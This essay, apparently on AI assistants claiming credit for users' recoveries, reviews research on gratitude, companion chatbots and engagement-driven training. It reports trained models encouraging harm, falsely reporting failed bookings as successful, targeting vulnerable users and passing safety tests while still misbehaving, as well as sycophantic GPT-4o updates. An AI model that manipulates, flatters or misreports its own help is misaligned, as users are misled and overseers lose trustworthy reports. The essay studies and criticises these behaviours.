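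Marketing researchers have looked for the same process in customers. Drawing on a laboratory experiment and a survey of business buyers and sellers, Robert Palmatier and colleagues (2009) argued that a seller's efforts to build a relationship make customers grateful, and that grateful customers reward the seller. *Gratitude mediates consumer responses to marketing communications* reports research that varied whether organisations presented their services as costly to provide, highly valuable and sincerely meant to help. This presentation affected what people said they would do as customers, mostly by changing how grateful they felt.

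The second study is closer to the case of an assistant taking credit, because the researchers changed how an organisation described its help. But it measured intentions, which people often don't act on. Neither study involved an AI assistant. Unlike most products, an assistant can itself describe the help it gave, in a private conversation, to someone who has just said how much better she feels.

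### Help that announces itself

If people become loyal because of help they notice, a company has a reason to make them notice it. But noticing it may not be best for them. Niall Bolger, Adam Zuckerman and Ronald Kessler (2000) had couples keep diaries while one partner prepared for the bar exam. Sometimes the other partner reported giving support that the candidate did not report receiving. This "invisible" support was associated with less depression and anxiety than support the candidate had noticed. One explanation is that noticing help can lower people's self-esteem or draw their attention back to the problem.

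Later research suggests that the quality of the help matters more than whether anyone notices it. In *The Paradox of Received Social Support*, Maisel and Gable (2009) followed 67 couples for 14 days and found much the same pattern as Bolger and colleagues. They then separated responsive support, which made people feel understood, valued and cared for, from unresponsive support. On days when only the recipient reported support, people who found it responsive were no sadder than on days when neither partner had shared a problem, and they felt 0.17 points more connected to their partner on a five-point scale. When the support felt unresponsive, they were sadder and felt 0.48 points less connected.

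When people gave invisible support that they themselves rated as unresponsive, their partners tended to be sadder, even though they hadn't noticed any support. Responsive support that went unnoticed did no harm, but it didn't bring the couple closer either. Only support that people noticed and found responsive went with a stronger bond, which fits Algoe's theory. A developer who wanted loyal users would therefore gain little from help that users don't notice.

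Help may do more for a person when they don't notice it. *Getting in Under the Radar* (2010) studied 85 couples who were filmed discussing a problem. People whose partners gave a lot of subtle support, but who reported receiving little, tended to come away less upset and with more self-efficacy. *When Visibility Matters* followed 61 couples for a year after they discussed a personal goal. Visible emotional support helped people feel supported if they were distressed during the conversation. Invisible support didn't affect how supported they felt, but it predicted more progress towards the goal over the year. These are correlations between partners, and other tests of invisible support have given inconsistent results, partly because researchers define it in different ways.

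Users usually know when an assistant has helped them, because they have just asked it to, but the assistant can still choose how much to emphasize its help. After Maya's interview, it could ask how she had prepared, or it could say that its CV had clearly worked. The research gives some support to the first approach. It doesn't justify hiding the help, and if Maya asks what the assistant contributed, it should tell her. A recap can also draw attention, months later, to help she barely noticed at the time, a problem that the studies of couples don't address.

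### Students who credited a chatbot with their lives

Some users credit a chatbot with saving their lives. In late 2021, Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used the companion chatbot Replika for more than a month. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024) reports that 30 of them, or 3%, said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One wrote that it had almost certainly been "solely responsible for me not taking my own life" at least once.

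The 30 students mentioned suicide without being prompted, and Replika may also have helped others who didn't bring it up. But the survey can't show what would have happened to the 30 without the chatbot, because suicidal crises often pass and the researchers had no comparison group. They recruited from a list of the app's users and required at least a month's use, so they would have missed most people who had tried Replika in a crisis, found it useless or upsetting, and left. Maples and colleagues warn of selection bias and call for more research before drawing conclusions about how well such chatbots work.

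Even if Replika did save lives, the chatbot's conversation may not have been the only reason. At the time, the app immediately referred users who mentioned suicidal thoughts to human services such as a crisis line, and clinical psychologists had written scripts for common therapeutic exchanges. A student who felt saved by "my Replika" might have been helped by a psychologist's words or by a person on the phone. The 30 were also more likely than other participants to see Replika as human-like, so they may have been more inclined to credit the character they talked to.

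404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* criticises the study for leaving out years of reports that Replika had driven users into crises. The article describes screenshots in which Replikas encouraged suicide. It also notes that the survey came before major changes to the app, and that the lead author runs an educational AI company. Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, was meanwhile promoting the findings on podcasts, especially those about suicide, so the students' gratitude became advertising for a product that had changed since they used it.

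This criticism doesn't show that any of the 30 were wrong. A chatbot can help one person through a terrible night and harm another. But when the company uses the study, it turns 30 people's beliefs about their own lives into a claim about what the app does for its users in general.

Of the 30, 37% said that Replika had stimulated their relationships with other people, 13% said it had displaced those relationships, and half reported neither. People can evidently be grateful to a chatbot without it displacing their human relationships, though the survey didn't measure loyalty.

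### When the product changes or disappears

Replika users showed how attached they were in 2023, when the company stopped its chatbots from taking part in romantic or erotic role-play after complaints about sexually aggressive messages. According to 404 Media, users felt abandoned by companions that some had relied on for years, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted crisis lines. The company soon restored erotic role-play for some users.

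The episode also shows that users can be attached to a chatbot and furious with the company behind it. When Replika later used Reddit to announce the Stanford study, one user replied that the app might have been helpful in 2021 but had since become "mentally and emotionally abusive". Any gratitude this user had felt for the older version did not extend to the new one.

The protests over OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o followed a similar course. Many of the #keep4o posts that gave a reason appealed to trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, but these appeals appeared in only about 14% of all the posts Wu collected. The appeals could be anything from a pleasant bedtime chat to a belief that GPT-4o had saved someone's life, and Wu did not count rescues or recoveries separately.

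Some users protested for reasons other than loyalty, such as thinking GPT-4o was the better product. Others may have been dependent on it and afraid they wouldn't cope without it, or may have been grieving for a character they enjoyed, without thinking it had helped them. To link loyalty to gratitude, researchers would need to ask people what they thought the model had done for them.

### A warmer assistant that was no more helpful

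An experiment can show whether a chatbot's behaviour causes attachment, which protest posts can't. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly an AI sought a relationship with its users. They identified a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that was associated with jokes, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. They then added or subtracted different amounts of this pattern to make five versions of the model, ranging from cold and formal to very warm.

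The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the versions and to a topic, either personal matters or politics. The participants talked to their version about that topic for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Participants' rating | Difference |
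|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

The warmer versions made people feel better understood without seeming any more helpful. Feeling understood is close to what Algoe and colleagues mean by responsiveness, so an AI can apparently provide one of the main ingredients of gratitude without giving more help. But the researchers didn't measure gratitude itself or have the AI claim credit for anything.

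Over the month, users became sadder about parting from the AI even though they felt less understood by it. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when they were about to lose daily access. The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. These changes don't fit a simple account in which users grow fonder of an AI as it understands them better.

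About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that giving people a warmer version instead of a colder one would lead to one more person like this for every 23 people, or for every 11 if the conversations were also personal. They describe the pattern as a sign of dependency. It looks more like craving than like Maya's fond refusal to switch, although the researchers measured wanting only by how sad people were when conversations ended. Another 45% came to both like and want the AI more, and some of them may have felt something closer to loyalty.

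At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two groups. The warmer versions did not produce more goodbyes on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

Using a warmer AI for a month had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social health compared with using a colder one. People who discussed personal matters ended up with very slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. The average participant therefore had no reason to thank the AI for a lasting improvement in wellbeing, though some individuals may have.

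Attachment peaked with a moderately warm version, and extreme warmth put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate level. But they never offered participants a rival assistant, and they asked about AI companionship in general, so the experiment shows that warmth can cause attachment but not that it causes loyalty to one product. A follow-up could let people switch to an equally good assistant and record who stays. If half of them first read an inflated account of how much the original had helped, the study would also test whether exaggerating an assistant's help increases loyalty to it.

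### When gratitude fits the help

Some of these users are probably right to be grateful. A student who was alone and suicidal at three in the morning, and who calmed down while talking to Replika, can reasonably think it helped. Kirk and colleagues' results hardly count against this, since they studied short daily chats among the general public, not people in crisis. 404 Media itself describes a man who said Replika had helped with his depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and panic, and had led him to value his wife more. He can reasonably be grateful for that without evidence from a randomised trial.

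Staying with a familiar helper can be sensible, too. People often keep a doctor who knows their history even when another is equally qualified. A new assistant would have to learn about Maya from the beginning, which is a practical reason to stay if she expects another bad spell. Her preference is loyalty in the sense used here only if she would still prefer the old assistant once the new one knew as much about her.

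If gratitude is a response to someone's goodwill, and a chatbot has none, Maya can be glad of its help but has nobody to thank. She could still be grateful to the people who built it, as a patient may be grateful to the inventors of a drug. That wouldn't oblige her to renew her subscription, since she has already paid them.

Gratitude can also be sincere and still do a person no good. *Find, remind, blind?* (Cazzell, Tsang and colleagues, 2023) challenges the common assumption that more gratitude is always better, drawing on theories that it is adaptive only in particular relationships. Much depends on whether Maya's gratitude matches the help she received. A well-edited CV deserves thanks, even warm thanks if the edit relieved a worry. But she would be too grateful if she thanked the assistant for rescuing her when the sleep routine did nothing and her mood lifted because of her running,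 her sister's calls or the passing of time. Judging how much the assistant helped is a separate problem. But if an inflated account of its help keeps her from switching, she is paying twice as much out of gratitude for something that may not have happened, and her sister may be getting less thanks than she deserves.

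## How training and engagement metrics could favour claims of credit

If gratitude keeps Maya paying for an assistant she could replace at half the price, the assistant's inflated account of its help earns money for the company. Nobody at the company has to plan this. Training makes higher-scoring phrasings more common, so one that scores only slightly better than the alternatives can spread to millions of conversations before anyone notices.

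OpenAI combines several reward signals in training, including whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because without it, training can produce strange text that scores well.

With that penalty, a short formula gives the ideal end point of training:

π*(y) ∝ π0(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here y is one possible reply, r(y) is its reward, and π0(y) and π*(y) are the probabilities that the model writes it before training and at the end point. Because of the exponential function, exp, adding a small amount to the reward multiplies the probability. β (beta) is the strength of the penalty, so a small β lets the reward dominate and a large β keeps the model close to where it began. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the probabilities still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

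Suppose many users ask for a look back at a hard year. At first, 5% of replies are self-crediting and 95% are honest. The reward is the chance of a thumbs-up, and β is 0.01. If self-crediting replies earn three more thumbs-ups per hundred than honest ones, their advantage is 0.03, which multiplies their odds by exp(0.03/0.01), or about 20. The odds of a self-crediting reply rise from 5 to 95 to about 100 to 95, a share of 51%.

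| Reward advantage of self-crediting replies | Their odds are multiplied by | Their share after training |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03 | 20.1 | 51% |
| +0.01 | 2.7 | 12.5% |
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.3% |

The numbers are invented, but in this example a difference of three thumbs-ups per hundred can make the habit ten times as common if users prefer such replies to honest ones, or nearly wipe it out if they prefer the honest ones. No single user would notice a difference that small.

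Real training usually stops short of this end point, and a stronger penalty makes the effect much weaker. With β at 0.1, an advantage of 0.03 would raise the share only to 6.6%. A reply that the model never writes can't become more common, because training multiplies its starting probability, which is zero. But self-crediting replies probably start above zero, since models learn from human writing, which has many stories of rescuers and turning points.

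Who gives the ratings also matters. Maya knows that her sister phoned every week, so she may mark down an account that leaves her sister out. A paid rater who compares two accounts of Maya's year has only the chats to go by and may prefer the warmer one.

### Ratings, return visits and renewals

A thumbs-up comes within seconds and records that Maya liked a reply. A return visit records that she opened the assistant again the next day or week, and a renewal records that she paid for another month, but neither shows why.

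A claim of credit could therefore get poor ratings but do well on the other measures. Maya might find "I pulled you through" irritating and click the thumbs-down. But if she half believed it, she might open the assistant at the next sign of trouble and keep her subscription just in case. An honest account might please her more and leave her confident enough to cancel.

Suppose a self-crediting reply lowers the chance of a thumbs-up by 0.03 but raises the chance of a return visit by 0.10, and the developer gives return visits half as much weight as ratings. The net advantage is −0.03 + 0.05 = 0.02. With β at 0.01, the share of such replies would rise from 5% to 28%, even though users were less likely to give them a thumbs-up. If the developer trained on ratings alone, the share would fall to 0.3%.

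Measures of engagement can also conflict. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) looked back at the use of Zo, an earlier Microsoft chatbot. People who had very many sessions exchanged fewer messages in each, and people who had very long sessions came back less often. A company could stop pursuing long sessions and still pursue frequent ones.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is an early and unusually open description of how to select chatbot replies for engagement. The researchers worked with Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They left the chatbot itself unchanged and trained a small model to predict how users would respond to a reply. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the user saw the one the model scored highest.

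The researchers took the labels from users' behaviour instead of paying people to label replies. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user sent another message, so the last reply of every conversation counted as a failure. Under that rule, "I noticed something about how you got through this" counts as engaging if Maya asks what it was, while "Enjoy the new job, you're ready for it" counts as a failure if she closes the app to go to work.

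The researchers also tried predicting whether the user would accept a reply without asking for another, and whether both things would happen. They gave each version to a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the same chatbot without selection.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
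| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The version that lengthened conversations the most had the smallest effect on bringing people back. In a separate test, a model that predicted top star ratings lengthened conversations by about 1%, which could have been chance. Ratings may have carried little information on this app, since 84% were the maximum.

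Irvine and colleagues showed that selecting replies by users' behaviour can bring more people back to a chatbot. They did not examine which kinds of reply were selected, so their study does not show whether this method favours claims of credit. They also did not measure dependence, and their users wanted entertainment. As a next step, they proposed retraining the chatbot itself on users' latest conversations.

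Renewals are harder to use in this way, because one payment follows hundreds of replies and nobody can tell which of them led to it. Companies can more easily use returns and renewals to choose between finished versions of a model. This is also a form of selection, but between whole models instead of single replies. If one version happened to take more credit and its users came back more often, the company could release it without having examined how it talks about users' lives.

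### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users reward replies that are bad for them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model that rarely behaved badly. Other language models played the users and gave the feedback. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the model to write more like the best-rated ones and less like the worst-rated ones.

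They used four kinds of conversation. Some simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to drink, steal or hurt someone. Others were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and asked for advice. A third set asked political questions. The rest wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see.

At first, the researchers made all the users receptive to bad replies. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The therapist encouraged violence and drug use, and the adviser left out the dangers of whatever the user was considering. The political chatbot agreed with extreme views. The booking assistant learned to report that failed bookings had gone through, because users gave poor feedback when it mentioned the error.

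The false booking is the closest of these to claiming credit, since the chatbot took credit for a success that had not occurred. The user would discover that outright lie at the airport, but Maya would find no such error in an account of her year in which the assistant credits itself.

Not all users are likely to reward harmful replies, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with smaller proportions of users who did. They wrote profiles implying that some users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot therapist and that others were independent. Only the first group gave good feedback to harmful encouragement. Even when that group made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could also identify them from other cues when the profiles did not describe anyone as gullible.

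The same formula applies to each kind of user separately. Suppose that 2% of users prefer self-crediting replies by 0.03, the other 98% prefer replies without them by 0.03, and the model can tell the two groups apart. With β at 0.01 and a starting share of 5%, the 2% would then get self-crediting replies 51% of the time and everyone else 0.3% of the time. The share across all users would fall from 5% to about 1.3%, so the average would appear to improve. The model could use long-term memory to tell the groups apart. The note that ChatGPT saved about a user who "relies heavily" on its advice resembles a line from one of these profiles.

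Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but the therapy and political chatbots still learned harmful habits from borderline conversations that the filter let through. The booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but began talking users out of travelling, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

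Filters might have a similar effect on claims of credit. A filter for false statements could catch "I got you the job" but miss an account that leaves out Maya's sister. If users rewarded the omission, training would then favour it over the cruder claim. This is a guess, because the researchers did not test accounts of users' lives.

Existing tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently on them from the original. The researchers also had some models write out their reasoning before they replied. These models almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so these passages don't show whether the model intended to manipulate anyone. They suggest that a developer who looked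 for openly selfish motives would seldom find them.

The main weakness of the study is that Williams and colleagues decided what the simulated users would reward. They chose feedback they thought plausible for a minority of people, then showed how training on it affected the models. Their models were also small by current standards, although the effect also appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model from another family. For evidence from people, they cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions.

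### What happened with real users

The best-known case outside the laboratory is the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, for which OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. OpenAI says that each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

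*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on the New York Times's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI tested several candidate versions of ChatGPT on small groups of users. Users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going, but OpenAI released it.

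In this case, ratings and return visits were both higher for the worse model. Vocal users complained after its release, and OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The company went back to the March version, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon described the last couple of updates, which included the March one, as too sycophantic.

OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy at the time. The company has since added one and says it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a release. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also promised changes to training and to the model's standing instructions. These measures target flattery and agreement, so they would be more likely to catch an assistant that accepts exaggerated thanks than one that takes credit unprompted.

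OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) states that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that the company cares more about whether users did what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes that satisfied users will subscribe "for the long haul". *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) repeated that the company does not optimise for time spent.

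Those promises concern length of use, but return visits and renewals are the signals more likely to reward dependence, and OpenAI openly values both. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the newer, safer model wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI says it tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to, which is often true. None of these documents says that the company rewards individual replies for bringing people back. They do show that return rates have influenced which version it releases, and choosing versions this way can favour those that bring people back, even if no one trains on return visits directly.

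### How users rate conversations that could mislead them

Better evidence on ratings comes from Sharma and colleagues' January 2026 study of Claude conversations. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript seldom shows whether any of this has happened, so the researchers mostly graded the potential for it.

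Reality distortion potential means that the assistant could give a user false beliefs or reinforce them, for example by confirming a delusion. Value judgement distortion potential arises when users let the assistant make moral judgements for them, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Action distortion potential arises when users let it make decisions or write messages that ought to reflect their own values.

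The 1.5 million conversations came from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest from none to severe. In a check against human graders, more than 95% of its grades were within one level of theirs. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe cases in the other two categories were rarer, but each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. At a hundred million conversations a day, the 0.076% rate would mean 76,000 conversations with severe reality distortion potential daily.

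Moderate and severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about health and wellness, compared with less than 1% of those about software. People who look back on a recovery with an assistant are therefore talking about the subjects where the risk is highest.

In the researchers' summaries, some users express plain dependence, saying things like "my brain cannot hold structure alone" and asking whether they should shower or eat first. They worry about message limits and dismiss therapy or family as unhelpful. About a quarter of the users in conversations with moderate or severe reliance had no working support from other people. Disempowerment potential was more common where reliance was greater, though the study can't show which came first.

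The researchers examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions had a higher thumbs-up rate than average. The pattern held across subjects, so it wasn't simply that people rate personal conversations more favourably than technical ones.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. Ratings were still above average when users had visibly adopted a false belief, but well below average when they had visibly acted or judged against their own values. Those lower-rated conversations often contained regret ("it wasn't me"). Users seem to give lower ratings when they notice the harm. If Maya believed the assistant's false claim of credit, she would have nothing to regret, so she might well rate the conversation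 highly.

Each rating covered a whole conversation, however, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. Users who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. The grading was not designed to find claims of credit.

High ratings do harm only if they affect the reward used in training, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model of the kind that supplies this reward. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies, such as requests to be told what to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each prompt, and a stronger model judged which of them supported disempowerment. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which keeps whichever of N replies the preference model scores highest. A larger N selects more strongly for replies that the preference model scores highly.

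They compared a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, with two artificial ones, one that always chose disempowering replies and one that always avoided them. With the standard model, the share of disempowering replies changed little as N grew. In the formula's terms, disempowering replies had a reward advantage close to zero, so a habit that starts at 5% would stay at about 5%.

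This is moderately good news, since it suggests that the reward did not simply reflect users' liking for such replies. But the prompts were artificial, and similar replies sometimes got different verdicts. That noise could hide a real preference in either direction. The test also covered only one company's preference model. A developer that added raw thumbs-ups to the reward, as OpenAI did in April 2025, could get a different result.

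### Whether users would rather hear praise of themselves

A serious objection is that training on ratings could make claims of credit rarer, because people tend to credit themselves for their successes and may dislike hearing that a chatbot rescued them. The April 2025 model told users that they were geniuses, and OpenAI itself attributed this to users liking flattery too much. Maya would then hear that she had done it all by herself, which would also be false and would also leave out her sister.

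But an assistant can praise a user and claim credit at the same time, as in "You did it, and I saw it in you first", which presents the assistant as the first to understand Maya. Some users seem to value an assistant in that role. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March 2025 OpenAI's leaders received many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

The formula shows how such a mixture could win. In this example, the starting shares and rewards are again invented, and β is 0.01.

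| Kind of reply | Share before training | Reward compared with an honest account | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest account | 80% | 0 | 31.4% |
| "You did it all yourself" | 10% | +0.02 | 29.0% |
| "You did it, and I saw it in you first" | 5% | +0.03 | 39.5% |
| "I pulled you through" | 5% | −0.03 | 0.1% |

Blunt claims of credit almost vanish, but honest accounts also fall, from 80% of replies to less than a third. A developer who counted only the blunt claims would wrongly conclude that training had solved the problem.

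With other rewards, simple flattery or honesty would score highest. The studies described here don't establish the real values, because none of them isolates credit-claiming as a trained behaviour. Irvine and colleagues selected replies without considering what the replies said about users. Williams and colleagues trained models to encourage, deceive and agree, and OpenAI's account concerns flattery. Sharma and colleagues come closest, but their category of reality distortion also includes conspiracy theories and guesses about what an ex-partner is thinking.

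To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare pairs of replies that differ only in who gets the credit, scoring ratings and return visits separately. The two measures could well favour different replies. Ratings seem more likely to favour praise of the user, since people rate a reply while they are enjoying the praise. Return visits depend on what Maya believes the next time she has a bad week. If she mainly remembers that she did it herself, she may not open the assistant, whereas "I saw it in you first" gives her a reason to go back and ask what it sees now.

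## What an honest account of the assistant's help contains

A developer who wanted to train an assistant out of lines like "I saw it in you first" would need to reward accuracy. Rewarding modesty would be a mistake, because an assistant that denies having helped Maya is also giving her a false account. An accurate assistant is careful about claims that begin "without me" and mentions any bad advice it gave.

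### What the assistant can tell Maya

The assistant can safely write "I edited your CV" because Maya can open the old chat and check it. "I supported your job search" describes the same edit but suggests weeks of involvement. If the assistant adds that it cut the CV to one page in March and moved her latest job to the top, Maya also learns something she can do herself next time.

If Maya has told the assistant about her sister, the running and the applications, it should mention them too. Other people it has never heard of may also have helped. It shouldn't guess who they were, but it can tell Maya that it knows only what was in their sixty chats and ask who else was around.

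Maya knows some things the assistant doesn't, such as whether she ever followed the sleep routine, so the assistant should ask before giving the routine any credit. Nobody knows whether she would have slept better anyway. The assistant may also be missing parts of the conversation without Maya realizing it. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) noted that a ChatGPT conversation can grow too long for the model to process. The system then keeps only the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. An assistant reviewing a very long conversation in June might see little of what was said in January, and it should tell Maya so if it can.

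An assistant can sometimes justifiably say what would have happened without its help. "Without my edit your CV would have been three pages long" is reasonable if Maya's last draft was three pages long and she was about to send it. "Without my edit you wouldn't have got the job" needs much stronger evidence, such as the employer saying they would have rejected the earlier version. No chat history could support "Without me you'd still be stuck."

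Suppose the assistant had also advised Maya in February to apply only for senior posts, and she then heard nothing for five weeks. An honest account includes that advice and applies the same standard of evidence to blame as to credit. The advice may have caused the silence, or there may have been fewer vacancies than in January. An assistant that writes "I fixed your sleep" but "February was a slow month" takes credit for the improvement without mentioning that its advice may have contributed to the silence. Apologising for ruining her spring would be just as inaccurate, because it would treat the advice as the known cause.

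OpenAI now asks for something similar when its models carry out tasks. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the current Model Spec in which a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. ChatGPT must not invent a death in the family, and before asking whether the user will pay, it must admit that it failed.

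An assistant loses nothing by admitting a mistake, though, which limits the value of its apology. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) argues that AI now shapes evaluations and decisions that no person or institution is prepared to take responsibility for. Ye's cases are peer reviewers who submit criticisms they can't defend and journalists who hide their use of AI, but the advice the assistant gave Maya in February raises the same problem. By Ye's standard, someone should be able to explain that advice, answer a challenge to it and correct it. The assistant can explain it, but only the company can make sure that the next jobseeker gets better advice.

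All this can fit into a short reply. If Maya writes "you saved me", she is being kind and hasn't asked for an audit. The assistant might answer:

> I'm glad you're well. I cut your CV down to a page in March, and I hope it helped. I also told you to hold out for senior posts, which I now think was bad advice. I only know what you've typed here, but you've often mentioned your sister's calls and the running. What do you think made the difference?

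### Dividing the credit with invented numbers

Maya might press the assistant to say what share of her recovery was due to it. No one can answer that without knowing how likely she was to recover with each possible combination of help.

| What is present besides time | Chance of recovery by June |
|---|---|
| Nobody's help or effort | 40% |
| Maya's effort | 60% |
| Her sister | 50% |
| The assistant | 45% |
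| Maya's effort and her sister | 75% |
| Maya's effort and the assistant | 70% |
| Her sister and the assistant | 55% |
| All three | 85% |

Maya's chance is 85% with all three and 75% without the assistant, so the assistant's counterfactual contribution is 10 percentage points. The same calculation gives 15 points for her sister and 30 for Maya. These figures can't be shares of one total, because they add up to 55 points, while all three together raised her chance by only 45, from 40% to 85%.

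The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to calculate shares that do add up. Each contributor's share is the amount they add when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order of joining.

| Order of joining | Maya adds | Sister adds | Assistant adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya, sister, assistant | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Maya, assistant, sister | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Sister, Maya, assistant | 25 | 10 | 10 |
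| Sister, assistant, Maya | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Assistant, Maya, sister | 25 | 15 | 5 |
| Assistant, sister, Maya | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 12.5 | 7.5 |

These averages add up to 45, and the other 40 points belong to time.

The assistant gets 10 points by one method and 7.5 by the other because some of its help works only in combination with Maya's effort. It adds 5 points by itself and another 5 if Maya is making an effort, since an edited CV helps only if someone sends it. Removing the assistant loses all 10 points. Shapley's method splits the joint 5 points equally between the assistant and Maya, which leaves the assistant with 7.5. Maya's sister also adds 5 points that depend on Maya's effort. Removing each contributor in turn counts both joint gains twice, once for Maya and once for the other contributor, which is why the total came to 55 instead of 45.

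If Maya wants to know whether the subscription is worth paying for, and her sister will keep phoning, the 10-point figure is more useful. The Shapley values would be more useful to someone who had to divide a prize.

The chance that Maya owes her recovery to the assistant differs from both figures. Of 100 people in her position with all three kinds of help, 85 would recover by June, compared with 75 without the assistant. If the assistant never prevents a recovery, it made the difference for 10 of the 85, or about 12%. If it helps some people recover and prevents others from recovering, the proportion could be higher, but no more than 25 of the 85, or 29%, because only 25 of the 100 would fail to recover without it. An assistant that told all 85 "without me you wouldn't be well by now" would be wrong about at least seven in ten of them, even though it had helped.

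If an account mentions only the passing of time and the chats, the assistant appears to be the source of all 45 points, six times the assistant's Shapley value.

Real cases don't come with a table like this. To fill it in, researchers would need eight groups of people like Maya who differed only in the help they had, but Maya lived through only one combination. A trial could randomly assign people to use an assistant, but it could hardly assign them a sister's help. Even a good trial would give an average, which might include some people the assistant helped a great deal and others it made worse. The answer also depends on what counts as a contributor. Treating Maya's running and her applications separately would double the number of rows to 16, and adding the friend who mentioned the vacancy would double it again. Splitting joint gains equally is also only a convention. Someone could reasonably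 argue that Maya deserves all of the extra 5 points from the CV because she sent it.

So an assistant that told Maya "I was 7.5 points of your recovery" would be making up the number. It would do better to describe what it did and let her judge how much that helped.

### Who did what in joint work

Maya's CV is an easier case than her mood, because the drafts are still in the chat. People are not very good at dividing the credit for joint work from memory. In 1979 the psychologists Michael Ross and Fiore Sicoly asked 37 married couples how responsible each partner was for 20 household matters, such as making breakfast. For 16 of the 20, the partners' claims added up to more than 100%. People also claimed too much responsibility for causing arguments, so they weren't only boasting. Ross and Sicoly suggested that people remember their own contributions more easily than their partner's.

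They also asked graduate students about their undergraduate theses. Students who had first thought about their supervisor's contribution gave the supervisor a larger share than students who had first thought about their own. An assistant that looks back by first listing everything it did could therefore lead Maya to give it a larger share, even if the whole list is true. It would be fairer to ask first what she remembers doing. This is an inference from research on people, since neither study involved a chatbot.

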